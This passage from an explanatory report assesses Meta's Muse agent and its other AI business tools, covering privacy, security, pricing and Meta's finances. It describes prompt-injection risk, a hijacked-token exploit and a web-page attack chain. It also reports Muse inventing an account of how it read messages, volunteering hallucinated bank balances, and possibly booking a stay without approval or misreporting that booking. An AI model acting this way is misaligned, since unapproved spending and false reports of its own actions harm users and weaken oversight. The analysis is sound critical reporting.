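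She may already have broken her confidentiality agreement, because such agreements commonly forbid sharing information with outsiders without the client's consent, whatever the outsider does with it. The same could be true if she had used ChatGPT or Claude, though a business contract limiting the provider's use of the data would make it easier to ask the client for permission.

Meta's policy very probably allows it to use the capture to develop its AI. A model is unlikely to repeat a spreadsheet that appeared once in its training data among billions of other documents, so a rival café is unlikely to learn of the closures by asking Meta AI. Meta says in an account of its training data that it de-identifies some data, but this protects people better than it protects companies. Someone in the trade could recognize the chain from a list of six branches and their sales, even without the client's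 name. A Meta employee or contractor might also see the capture, since the policy allows human review.

The effect on ads would probably be small. If the consultant lives where Meta uses chats to choose ads, she might see more ads for accounting software. Business closures aren't among the topics Meta excludes when choosing ads.

Google's rules probably wouldn't protect the figures, even if the spreadsheet were a Google Sheet open in the consultant's browser. The rules cover data that an app gets through Google's connection, and Meta AI got the figures from her screen. If it had opened the same sheet through the Workspace connection, Google's bans on using the data for advertising and training would normally have applied. Sharing the window therefore gives her client less protection, though she might reasonably think the two methods are interchangeable.

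She could have avoided the problem by typing out the formula and the error message, which contain nothing about the cafés. If Meta AI needed to see the layout, she could have shared a copy of the spreadsheet with invented names and numbers. Deleting the chat afterwards wouldn't undo the disclosure or any training Meta had already done.

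## Muse on the Mac: whether Meta's agent can be trusted to act

The Meta AI Mac app can suggest a corrected formula for the consultant's spreadsheet, but she has to type it in herself. Four weeks after releasing the app, Meta offered Mac owners an agent that could type it in for her.

Meta launched the Muse agent on 8 September 2026. At first it worked mainly on a computer in Meta's cloud, using its own browser and the accounts people connected to it. Nine days later, as Hall reported, Meta added a Mac app that lets the agent work in programs on the user's own machine. People who use it rely on Meta's privacy policy, on the model to understand what they want, and on the software around the model to stop attackers from misusing it.

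### How Muse sends an email

Each user's Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine, a computer that exists in software and shares hardware with others but is walled off from them. Meta says that this machine, which it calls Muse Secure VM, holds both the agent and the user's data, and that no other user's agent can reach it. The user can watch the browser as Muse works, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

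Suppose the bakery owner asks Muse to email her flour supplier and move Thursday's delivery to Wednesday. She has already connected her email account and chosen whether Muse may only read her mail or also send it.

1. Muse asks to search her mail for the supplier's last message. The request goes to Sentinel, a separate system that controls Muse's access to the internet and to connected services.
2. Sentinel compares the request with her permissions. She has allowed Muse to read her mail, so Sentinel lets the request through.
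3. Muse reads the supplier's message, drafts a reply and asks to send it.
4. Sentinel can allow this, block it or refer it to the owner. If she gave Muse read-only access, Sentinel should block it. If she gave Muse permission to send, she still gets a request for approval, because Meta treats sending an email as a sensitive action.
5. She approves, the email goes out, and Muse records it in an audit trail that she can check later.

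Muse never receives its owner's password, so a malicious web page can't trick it into revealing one. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, explains that the virtual machine stores credentials outside the part where the agent runs. Sentinel adds the real credential only as a request leaves for the email service. Similarly, Link, a payment service from Stripe, hides the owner's real card details by creating a card number that works only once.

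Meta has good reason to put a separate system in charge of access. It acknowledged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that the first version of the model, like many of its competitors, was vulnerable to prompt injection when acting as an agent. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that tests before Muse's launch found the same weakness, with attacks occasionally getting past the guardrails. If a supplier's email contained a hidden instruction to send the bakery's customer list to a stranger, Muse might obey it. Sentinel should then block the outgoing message or show it to the owner first.

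According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whatever leaves the virtual machine against policies that authorize it. That should work well when a harmful action looks different from the ones the owner has allowed, but it helps less when they look alike. For example, Muse might email the right supplier but ask for the wrong Wednesday. Muse has permission to draft and propose that email, and probably only the owner will notice the wrong date.

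### Approving without reading

Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively, which makes the agent less safe. Muse therefore asks for approval before taking more sensitive actions, but goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized.

An invented example shows when this works. Suppose Muse takes 1,000 actions for the bakery in a month, and 10 of them are harmful mistakes. If it asks about all 1,000, the owner may properly read only one request in five and catch about 2 of the mistakes. If it asks about only the 100 most sensitive actions, and 8 of the 10 mistakes are among them, she may read nine requests in ten and catch about 7.

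But if only 2 of the mistakes are among the 100, she catches about 2, no more than before, and Muse makes the other 8 without asking her. Asking less often is therefore safer only if Meta can predict where the serious mistakes will be. Purchases and emails are sensible places to look, but a wrong entry in the order spreadsheet, which might seem low-risk, could also leave a family without a birthday cake.

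Narrow permissions can help with this. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. The bakery owner might let Muse answer the flour supplier until Friday, while she is away, but still approve everything else herself. Setting these limits takes effort, though, and an owner who got an agent to save time may choose the broadest option.

Summer Yue, a Meta employee, has experienced the risk of letting an agent act. Her account of how another agent, OpenClaw, deleted files from her Mac after she had given it access to her email attracted wide attention.

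### Muse's privacy settings

Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations or the data in users' virtual machines with its ad systems. It makes no comparable promise for Meta AI chats. Muse also shows no ads, although Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce in Muse. As with Incognito Mode, Meta could still learn about the agent's purchases from shops that report their sales to it.

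By default, Meta can train its models on what people ask Muse, but users can opt out. They can also disconnect a service, change what Muse may do with it, or tell Muse to forget something it has learned about them. A business owner who tries the agent should opt out of training before she connects her email.

### Muse on the Mac

On the Mac, Muse can work with files, messages, the calendar, notes and mail in their own programs, according to a TechCrunch report that Tsai reprints. The bakery owner could ask it to find last week's wedding cake photo on her Mac and send it to the couple in Messages. The app keeps running after she closes its window. *Meta expands Muse agent connections, launches Muse for Mac* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta also added connections to more services at about the same time.

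A Meta spokesperson said in Ma (2026), *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, that before Muse can act on a Mac, the user has to allow Accessibility and Screen Recording and then confirm the choice on a settings screen. Meta AI's window sharing needs the same two permissions, but macOS grants them to each app separately, so allowing them for Meta AI does not allow them for Muse. By putting computer control in a new app, Meta avoided adding it to one that people had already given those permissions for a narrower purpose. However, the permission requests look the same for both apps and don't show the owner how much more Muse can do with them.

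Meta's cloud protections also cover the Mac less completely. Muse still runs in its virtual machine, so whatever it reads on the Mac presumably has to be sent there. Sentinel controls what leaves the virtual machine, but an email that Muse sends by clicking a button in Apple's Mail program leaves from the Mac. Muse's instructions to the Mac app probably pass through Sentinel, but it is unclear whether Sentinel can distinguish a click that opens an email from one that sends it.

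### Jason Aten's messages

Within days of the Mac release, Jason Aten, an *Inc.* contributing editor, posted screenshots in which Muse asked him about a conversation he was having in Messages. He said he had never given it access. When he asked how it knew, Muse replied, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." It had no good answer when he asked how it got the previews, according to a report in The Verge that Tsai quotes.

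The accusation soon grew when AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) reported that Muse was uploading old and new messages to Meta's cloud, even when the user had told it not to. The agent runs in the cloud, so uploading is probably a normal part of how it works. The serious charge is that it did so against the user's wishes.

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said on 30 September that the company did not believe Muse had read Aten's messages without his consent.

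The best independent evidence supports part of Meta's denial. In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), Manton Reece, who develops Micro.blog, a blogging service with a Mac app, describes testing two ways Muse might have accessed the messages. He first added code to his own app, which like Muse runs outside Apple's sandbox, to open the database where Messages keeps its history. macOS blocked the attempt because he had not granted the app the Full Disk Access permission. He then had his app try to go through Terminal, a program that may already have that permission. macOS displayed a request for approval, which he thought Aten would have noticed.

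Reece's tests make it unlikely that Muse secretly opened the database, but it could still have read the messages from the screen. An app with Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions can read the text in an open Messages window, though neither permission mentions Messages. In November, Reuters found that Muse could read messages this way in a different program on a Mac. If Aten had turned on both permissions so that Muse could do other work, he could honestly say that he never gave it access to his messages, and Meta could say that he had consented. This may not be what happened, and Reece thought it would be very hard to establish afterwards.

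Muse's own explanation is poor evidence either way, because a language model can give a plausible account of how it learned something without having any record of how it actually did. Reece concluded that the agent had made up its story about notifications. The audit trail should be a better guide if it lists what Muse has read as well as what it has done. Meta describes the trail as complete, but a user in Aten's position would need it to show which program each piece of information came from.

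Reece was fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the Messages database without permission, but he expected the denial to convince few people because of Meta's privacy record. He compared the suspicion to the widespread belief that Instagram listens through phone microphones to choose ads, which he said had no evidence behind it.

### The flaw Patrick Wardle found

The second controversy of September concerned an undisputed flaw. According to Waichulis (2026) in *Security Bite*, Meta had heavily promoted Muse's security in the two weeks before the flaw came to light, citing Secure VM, Sentinel and bug bounties of up to $300,000.

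On 21 September, four days after the Mac release, Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher who once worked for the US National Security Agency, disclosed a zero-day (an unpatched flaw) in the app. He found that malicious software on the Mac could redirect the app's dictation traffic and capture the token that authenticates the user to Meta's servers, which would let an attacker take control of the agent. In his demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked session to get the location of a linked iPhone, so the damage could spread beyond the Mac.

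An attacker first had to get software running under the user's account, which is a substantial hurdle. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs stressed this when he called the flaw a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit. In a privilege escalation, software that already has some access gains more.

That description is accurate, but the extra access matters a great deal with an agent. Malware on a Mac normally can't read messages or record the screen unless the user grants it permission. Wardle's malware needed no special macOS permissions because it could take over an agent that already had them. The more the owner lets Muse do, the more an attacker gains by taking it over. Wardle also noted that an attacker wouldn't need to be at the keyboard, because they could trick someone into running the necessary command.

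Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting that made the redirection possible, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. According to Columbus, the attack bypassed the protections in Meta's cloud because Meta's servers accepted the stolen token as the user's. The quick repair is to Meta's credit, but Meta had shipped the setting in an app with unusually broad access, and an outsider found it within four days.

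On 24 November, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that researchers had found a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats. A web page is a more worrying starting point for an attack than Wardle's, because an agent with its own browser routinely opens web pages.

### Complaints from Meta's own employees

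The largest set of complaints came from Meta employees who had tested Muse. On 18 November, Reuters reported on more than two dozen of their internal posts.

While one employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather, it added the balances of two bank accounts, unprompted. Muse offered to message someone selling a coffee table in a chat with another employee, who called it "not my conversation". Some staff feared that Muse was mixing up accounts and showing people one another's data.

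A member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave them a different explanation. Meta had built in prompts that push the agent to engage users between sessions, and Muse appeared to be responding by making things up. He wrote that the inventions tended toward "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. Meta called the cases isolated and said it had fixed many of the hallucinations, according to Constantin (2026) in *An extreme privacy violation*.

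Ma states that the odd messages were confirmed as hallucinations, but Constantin writes that Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the data or leaked it. Meta's explanation is plausible, since language models make up convincing details. An easy way to test it for the bank balances would be to check whether the employee had accounts at those banks and what was in them. Unless someone outside Meta does a check like that, a leak remains possible.

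Hallucinations would harm privacy less than leaks, but they would still be a problem in an agent that handles a business. A bakery owner who believes an invented balance may order flour she can't pay for. The cause, prompts that encourage the agent to start conversations, is also awkward for Meta because Zuckerberg promised an agent that would share its user's goals, and few users want to hear from their agent more often. Such prompts serve Meta's interest in engagement at least as much as the user's interest in getting work done.

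One employee complained that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta had said at launch that Muse would check with people before making a purchase. If the booking was real, either that safeguard failed or the employee approved the purchase without realizing it. If Muse only claimed to have made the booking, the safeguard worked but the agent misreported its own actions, which would also make it hard to supervise.

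The most solid finding concerns Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Muse reminded one employee to answer a Signal message from her sister, and the employee called this "an extreme privacy violation". Reuters worked with Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, to check whether Muse could read such messages. According to Constantin, it could read them on an Android phone through notifications and on a Mac through screenshots and Apple's accessibility features, but it could not read them on an iPhone.

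Muse read the messages only after the user's device had decrypted them, so it did not break Signal's encryption. The sister never agreed to let Meta's agent read her messages.

A Meta employee found that Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default, but Meta's spokesperson said that users have to opt in, that the option isn't specific to Muse, and that employees test different versions from those the public gets. Both accounts could be true if the default applied only to a test version. On the Mac, the extra confirmation screen makes it hard to grant access by accident, but users could easily grant it without realizing that it covers encrypted chats.

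The two dozen posts show that these failures happen, but not how common they are. The number is small compared with the app's more than 10 million downloads. However, the posts came from a much smaller group, and people outside Meta have no internal forum that a reporter could later read.

### Muse in a workplace

A business also has to know what its employees have connected to Muse. Columbus tested Muse as an employee might. The first request, 79 words long, produced a working app for tracking sales deals, and six more requests added features such as importing data. The app added up four deals correctly, rejected invalid numbers with a visible error and left blank fields blank instead of counting them as zero. In a separate test, Muse wrote a row of data into a live Google Sheet in nine seconds.

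These are good results for a tool that needed no programming, but one small app and one spreadsheet row are weak evidence of how Muse would handle a month of orders. The test used a personal Google account, so it didn't show whether a company's security software would have detected Muse's activity.

Columbus found no central way for a company to see what Muse can access. The audit trail is for the individual user, and Meta's launch documents describe no console for administrators. When an employee connects an account through a normal sign-in screen, the company can often see that in its own records. But if the employee gives Muse an API key, a code that lets one program use another, tools that detect only sign-ins will miss it. So the consultant's employer might not know that an agent could read her client's files.

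Other companies may also refuse to deal with the agent. Ma reports that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site and JPMorgan Chase won't let agents enter customers' accounts and act for them. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. The bakery owner should check a supplier's terms before letting Muse order from it, because she could lose an account she needs.

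### The promised confidential version

Meta has promised stronger privacy than Muse's settings now provide. A version called Muse Confidential VM would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's data and conversations. Only the user would hold the key, so even Meta could not read the contents. In September 2026, Meta said it would introduce this version "later this year". It is unclear whether it had done so by early December.

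If Confidential VM works as described, it would address the concerns of critics who distrust Meta itself, much as Incognito Mode does for chats with Meta AI. Outside experts would have to examine the design before anyone could be sure it works that way.

Encryption would do much less to prevent the failures people have reported so far. Muse has to read the owner's data to work, so it could still invent a bank balance or misunderstand a request. An attacker with a stolen token might still be able to give the agent orders. On the Mac, Muse could still read a Signal message from the screen, even if Meta no longer could. An owner who wants to try the agent before then could give it read-only access to one email account and leave the Mac permissions off. She would lose much of what distinguishes Muse from Meta AI, but she would mostly see its mistakes before her customers did.

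## Whether businesses and creators will use and pay for these tools

By the autumn of 2026, Meta offered the bakery owner several AI products for her business that overlapped a good deal, most of them free to start with. Meta now has to keep businesses using them and earn enough from that use to justify its spending on AI.

### Where the Mac app fits among Meta's work tools

In the Mac app, Meta AI answers questions about a business's posts, ads and documents. The assistant in Ads Manager, which Meta launched worldwide in the spring of 2026, covers only ads. In June, Meta also introduced an assistant for Facebook creators.

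Meta Business Agent chats with a company's customers. Suppose someone messages a bakery on WhatsApp at 11 p.m. to ask for a gluten-free cake on Saturday. According to Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026), the agent can reply in the customer's language and the bakery's usual tone, recommend a cake from the catalog and close the sale. The owner decides when staff should take over. For a select group of businesses, the agent also prepares a morning briefing on the chats they missed overnight.

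Meta's older business chatbots mostly followed fixed rules. In Reuters' *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026), product chief Naomi Gleit said Meta now wanted its new agent to complete payments, process bookings and place orders. Larger companies can build custom agents on a separate Business Agent Platform, which connects to hundreds of outside systems, such as the online shop software Shopify.

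Anyone can message an agent like this, including people who want to manipulate it. In the week of the launch, hackers got Meta's AI support chatbot to give them access to high-profile Instagram accounts. Gleit said the chatbot had only exposed a faulty technical check in a separate system, but that distinction would matter little to a business that lost its account this way.

| Product | Mainly for | What it does |
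|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Creators and small businesses | Analyzes posts, ads and documents and suggests changes |
| Ads Manager assistant | Advertisers | Advises on Meta ads |
| Meta Business Agent | Businesses with many customer messages | Answers customers, books appointments and takes orders |
| Muse for Small Business | Small business owners | Works toward a goal across connected accounts, with the owner's approval |
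| Meta Enterprise Platform | Businesses, probably larger ones in the main | Sells Muse and Meta's other AI tools |

If the bakery owner wants to know why last week's ad did badly, she can ask Meta AI, the Ads Manager assistant or Muse. Business Agent may eventually compete with them too, because Meta plans to have it research markets and connect to calendars.

Gleit told Reuters in June that she was working to consolidate Meta's agents because small businesses kept asking for "one place that can do all the things". Over the next four months, Meta released the Mac app, Muse and Muse for Small Business. The overlap matters because Meta's privacy promises differ between products. If a business owner asks Meta AI about profit margins, the question could influence the ads she sees. Meta says the same question would not affect her ads if she asked Muse.

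### Muse for Small Business and Meta Enterprise Platform

Muse for Small Business is the ordinary Muse agent with extra skills and connections. *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists connections to QuickBooks for bookkeeping, Stripe for payments, Slack for messaging, Canva for design, and Shopify. Owners can also add custom connections to services that Meta doesn't yet support.

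The bookkeeping and sales records may be the most useful addition, because Muse can use them to check the sales that Meta credits to its ads. For example, it could count a bakery's cake orders in Shopify while the owner paused one set of ads, then tell her whether total orders had fallen. She would probably have to ask for that test, since Meta has little reason to suggest it.

Muse can also look for unusual expenses, draft a growth plan, flag emails that need an answer and prepare first drafts. Some of this work is easier for the owner to check than the rest. If Muse finds that the flour bill doubled in October, she can open the bill to confirm it, but she may not know for a year whether a suggestion to start selling wedding cakes was good.

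Foroudian (2026), in *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations*, reports that an owner can set a goal as broad as "find new customers" or "run my business". Muse then works through the steps and keeps the owner updated. Meta promises that Muse won't publish, send or spend anything without the owner's approval, so the owner still has to make those decisions. Given the Meta employee's complaint about an unapproved Airbnb booking, owners would be wise to test that promise on small purchases first.

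Meta announced its Enterprise Platform on 28 September, the day before Muse for Small Business. Meta (2026) says the platform is meant "to help businesses use AI to grow" and names Chirantan "CJ" Desai as its chief. Desai was then running the database company MongoDB. *Next major pillar* (Dina, 2026) reports that the platform will sell Muse and Meta's other AI tools to businesses, and that MongoDB's shares fell as much as 27% on the news. The fall is better evidence of how much investors valued Desai than of how well the platform will do.

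Meta had already formed a team called Enterprise Solutions in the spring, which planned to place engineers in large customers' offices to write custom code and connect AI tools to their existing systems. PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI* traces the method to the software company Palantir and notes that Meta's competitors had adopted it too. OpenAI, for example, had set up a subsidiary for this work with more than $4 billion. It is unclear how Enterprise Solutions fits into the new platform. Small businesses such as bakeries can't expect a visiting engineer, so the tools for them have to work without one.

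### What the tools cost

The Muse agent has a free tier and two paid plans, at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang told Axios that "the vast majority of users" should be able to do what they need for free, and that the paid plans help cover the computing costs of heavy users. Muse for Small Business is also free for most uses.

Meta AI is also free, and a Meta One subscription raises its limits. It is unclear what Meta One costs, exactly how much more use it allows, or what the limits are on Muse's three tiers. An owner would therefore have trouble knowing in advance which plan she needs.

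Business Agent was initially free in June, and Meta said paid subscriptions would follow "in the coming months". *Meta offers new AI messaging options for businesses* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the worldwide release as coming through paid subscriptions, which fits Meta's longer-term plan better than its free initial offer. It is unclear whether Meta had begun to charge by December.

If the bakery owner makes $35 on each birthday cake, as in the earlier example, one extra order a month would cover the $20 Muse plan and three would cover the $100 plan. These must be orders she would not have received without Muse, though, and those are hard to identify. Saved time is easier to notice, and the $20 plan would be good value if it saved her two hours of bookkeeping a month.

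Meta's free tier may be harder competition for its paid plans than rival products are, because business owners who ask for only a weekly report and a few email drafts may never reach the free limit. Those who reach it can compare Muse with Claude's Cowork, which also starts at $20 a month and comes from a company that doesn't sell them advertising.

### How Meta could earn from free tools

Meta can make money from these products even if few people subscribe. Better advice may persuade businesses to buy more ads. Business Agent could also increase ad sales, because Meta sells ads that open a chat with the advertiser, and those ads are worth more when an agent answers at once. Someone who taps such an ad at midnight and gets no answer may buy elsewhere, and the advertiser may then decide that the ad was a waste.

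Meta's advertising revenue was $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The table compares a small increase in that figure with hypothetical cases for subscriptions. The numbers of Muse accounts and businesses on Business Agent come from Meta, but the shares of people who pay and the Business Agent fee are made up.

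| Case | Extra revenue in a quarter |
|---|---|
| Ad revenue rises by 1% | $631 million |
| All 10 million Muse accounts pay $20 a month | $600 million |
| 5% of Muse accounts pay $20 a month | $30 million |
| One million businesses pay $20 a month for Business Agent | $60 million |

A 1% rise in ad revenue would be worth more to Meta than a $20 subscription from every Muse account it had reported by October. If the bakery owner spends $500 a month on ads, a 4% increase in her budget would bring Meta as much revenue as her $20 Muse subscription. Meta also has to pay for the computing power to run her agent, so the extra ad spending is probably more profitable.

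This helps explain why Meta gives so much away, and it strengthens the worry about biased ad advice. Meta could change that balance by finding other sources of income. If it adds commerce to Muse, it could take a share of the purchases the agent makes. Meta will presumably also use the Enterprise Platform to pursue contracts with large companies, which could bring in far more per customer than $20 a month.

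### How many people use them

Meta's largest figure for business use is for Business Agent. In June, the company said more than one million businesses were already using one on WhatsApp and Messenger. Reuters specified that they were using earlier chatbot versions, so the figure is better evidence of demand for automatic replies than for an agent that takes orders. It could also include businesses that turned the feature on and rarely look at it.

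Alongside that number, Meta cited more than one billion active threads with businesses every day across WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. This second figure measures how many conversations an agent might help with, but not how many an agent answers or how many customers give up and ask for a person.

The Muse agent had a strong start. On 22 September, two weeks after the launch, John Gruber noted in a post that Tsai reprints that it was still first among free iPhone apps in the US App Store. Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October, on the call covered in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

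An App Store ranking reflects how an app's recent downloads compare with those of other apps. The app is free, so many people probably downloaded it out of curiosity. Creating an account takes a little more commitment, but Meta would still count someone who asked Muse one question in September and never returned. The announced figure would be 10 million whether 9 million of those people used Muse every week or only 1 million did. OpenAI's weekly figure for its Codex agent is more informative because it leaves out people who have stopped using it.

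The total of 10 million accounts also doesn't separate businesses from personal users. Meta added the small-business features three weeks after Muse launched, so many account holders may have signed up for other reasons.

It is unclear how many people use the Meta AI Mac app. Muse's numbers can't be used as an estimate, and most of Muse's early users probably had that agent on a phone. Figures for Meta AI as a whole would also be a poor estimate, because the assistant is built into Instagram and WhatsApp, where people can use it without looking for it.

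Even a count of active users could mislead, because it might include owners who no longer read what the assistant produces. EMARKETER describes Meta AI as an "always-on business advisor". Once a bakery owner has set up a weekly report, the assistant produces it whether or not she opens it. The share of owners who still read their reports after three months would be a more useful figure.

Praise from partners is weaker evidence than any of these numbers. Cameron Adams, Canva's product chief, called Muse "an exciting leap" in a statement that Pogorelec quotes. But Canva benefits when Muse users open its templates, and Adams described what the connection between Muse and Canva makes possible but did not say how many people had found it useful.

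The technology writer M.G. Siegler reported that the most common response to his article on Meta's Muse agent was some version of "I will never trust Meta with my data". His readers follow technology closely, and those who feel strongly are more likely to write in, so they are a poor sample of business owners. An app can also reach number one, with millions of sign-ups, while many other people refuse to use it. Business owners who handle customers' details have more reason than most to refuse.

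### Whether the tools improve results

Meta's ad business grew quickly in 2026, but that growth doesn't show that its assistants help advertisers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), Meta showed 10% more ads in the third quarter than a year earlier, and the average price per ad rose 14%. Together they account for nearly all the growth in revenue:

1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254, or about 25%

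The price may have risen because ads had become better at selling things, so advertisers were willing to pay more for each one, or because more advertisers were competing for the same space. With prices 14% higher, the bakery owner's $500 buys about 12% fewer ads. She comes out ahead only if each ad brings in over 14% more profit than before.

Meta's AI systems choose which ads each person sees, and did so long before the Meta AI assistant could read anyone's ad account. Improving those systems would raise ad revenue even if nobody used the assistant.

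A randomized trial could isolate the assistant's effect. Meta, or preferably someone else with access to the data, could pick 2,000 small advertisers at random, give half of them the connected assistant and compare the two groups' profits after six months. The comparison would have to use the businesses' own financial records, not Meta's purchase counts. Comparing owners who chose the assistant with owners who didn't would be misleading, since the first group may be more interested in marketing and might have grown faster anyway. It is unclear whether Meta has run such a trial.

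### Meta's third-quarter results

Advertising still pays for nearly everything Meta does in AI. The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025, in billions of dollars. Other revenue is the total minus advertising.

| | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 63.06 | 50.08 |
| All other revenue | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Capital spending | 34.91 | 19.4 |
| Operating income | 12.99 | 20.54 |
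| Free cash flow | −2.12 | 10.63 |

Other revenue includes headsets, glasses and the fees companies pay to send messages on WhatsApp, so Meta's direct income from AI subscriptions was well below $1.54 billion. Even the full $1.54 billion would be less than a twentieth of the quarter's capital spending.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta. Data centers last for years, so a company shouldn't expect to earn back their cost in the quarter it builds them. Meta also uses many of the same computers to choose ads and posts, which brings in money now. The drop in operating income was due to a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating income would have risen about 11%.

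Even without the settlement, Meta's expenses grew faster than its revenue over the year, by about 36% compared with 26%. Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose 28% in the previous quarter while operating income fell 8%. Capital spending is the main pressure on cash. It rose by about $15.5 billion over the year, more than free cash flow fell.

Meta's shares rose in after-hours trading after its October results. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026. Before the results, Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote that investors still wanted to know how such spending would produce returns for shareholders.

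### The case for optimism and the case for doubt

Zuckerberg said in Meta (2026) that "our investments are paying off". The best support for this is Meta's advertising revenue, which was $13 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025. If AI caused even a modest part of that increase, it earned Meta more than any plausible number of $20 subscriptions would have. On this reading, the Mac app and Muse don't need to make money soon, because they give businesses more reasons to run their marketing through Meta. Meta can offer the tools to business owners who already manage their pages there.

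Zuckerberg also told analysts that the Muse agent could be highly profitable within several years, and that Meta planned to make it ten times as efficient in its use of computing power within a year, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). If, hypothetically, 10 million accounts each cost Meta $5 a month to run, a tenfold gain would cut the monthly bill from $50 million to $5 million, making a free tier much easier to sustain. The saving would disappear if people responded by giving their agents ten times as much work, which is roughly what Meta hopes they will do.

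Doubters can point to Meta's record in business software, where PYMNTS argues that the company's weakness is more institutional than technical. In 2016 Meta launched Workplace, a version of Facebook for companies, to compete with products such as Slack. Workplace struggled with worries about data security and didn't connect well to companies' other tools. Meta closed it in 2026 after years of decline.

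Muse for Small Business largely fixes the second of those faults by connecting to more than a dozen outside services, including Slack. The worries about data security remain, and an agent that reads a company's financial records gives people more to worry about than a workplace chat service did. Meta's ad growth has also slowed, from 33% in the first quarter to 26% in the third. The slowdown makes it harder to credit the new tools with a surge in advertising, though it doesn't show that they failed.

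Many small businesses will probably use the free tools, at least occasionally, because they already have accounts and a first try costs nothing. There is much less reason to think they will pay. Wang expects most people to stay on Muse's free tier, and Meta's figures so far don't include how many have chosen a paid plan.

Workplace's closure also gives the bakery owner a practical reason to be careful. If Meta dropped Muse for Small Business, her orders would still be in Shopify and her accounts in QuickBooks. But she would lose the routines she had set up and whatever the agent had learned about her customers, so she should keep her own copy of anything important that Muse produces.
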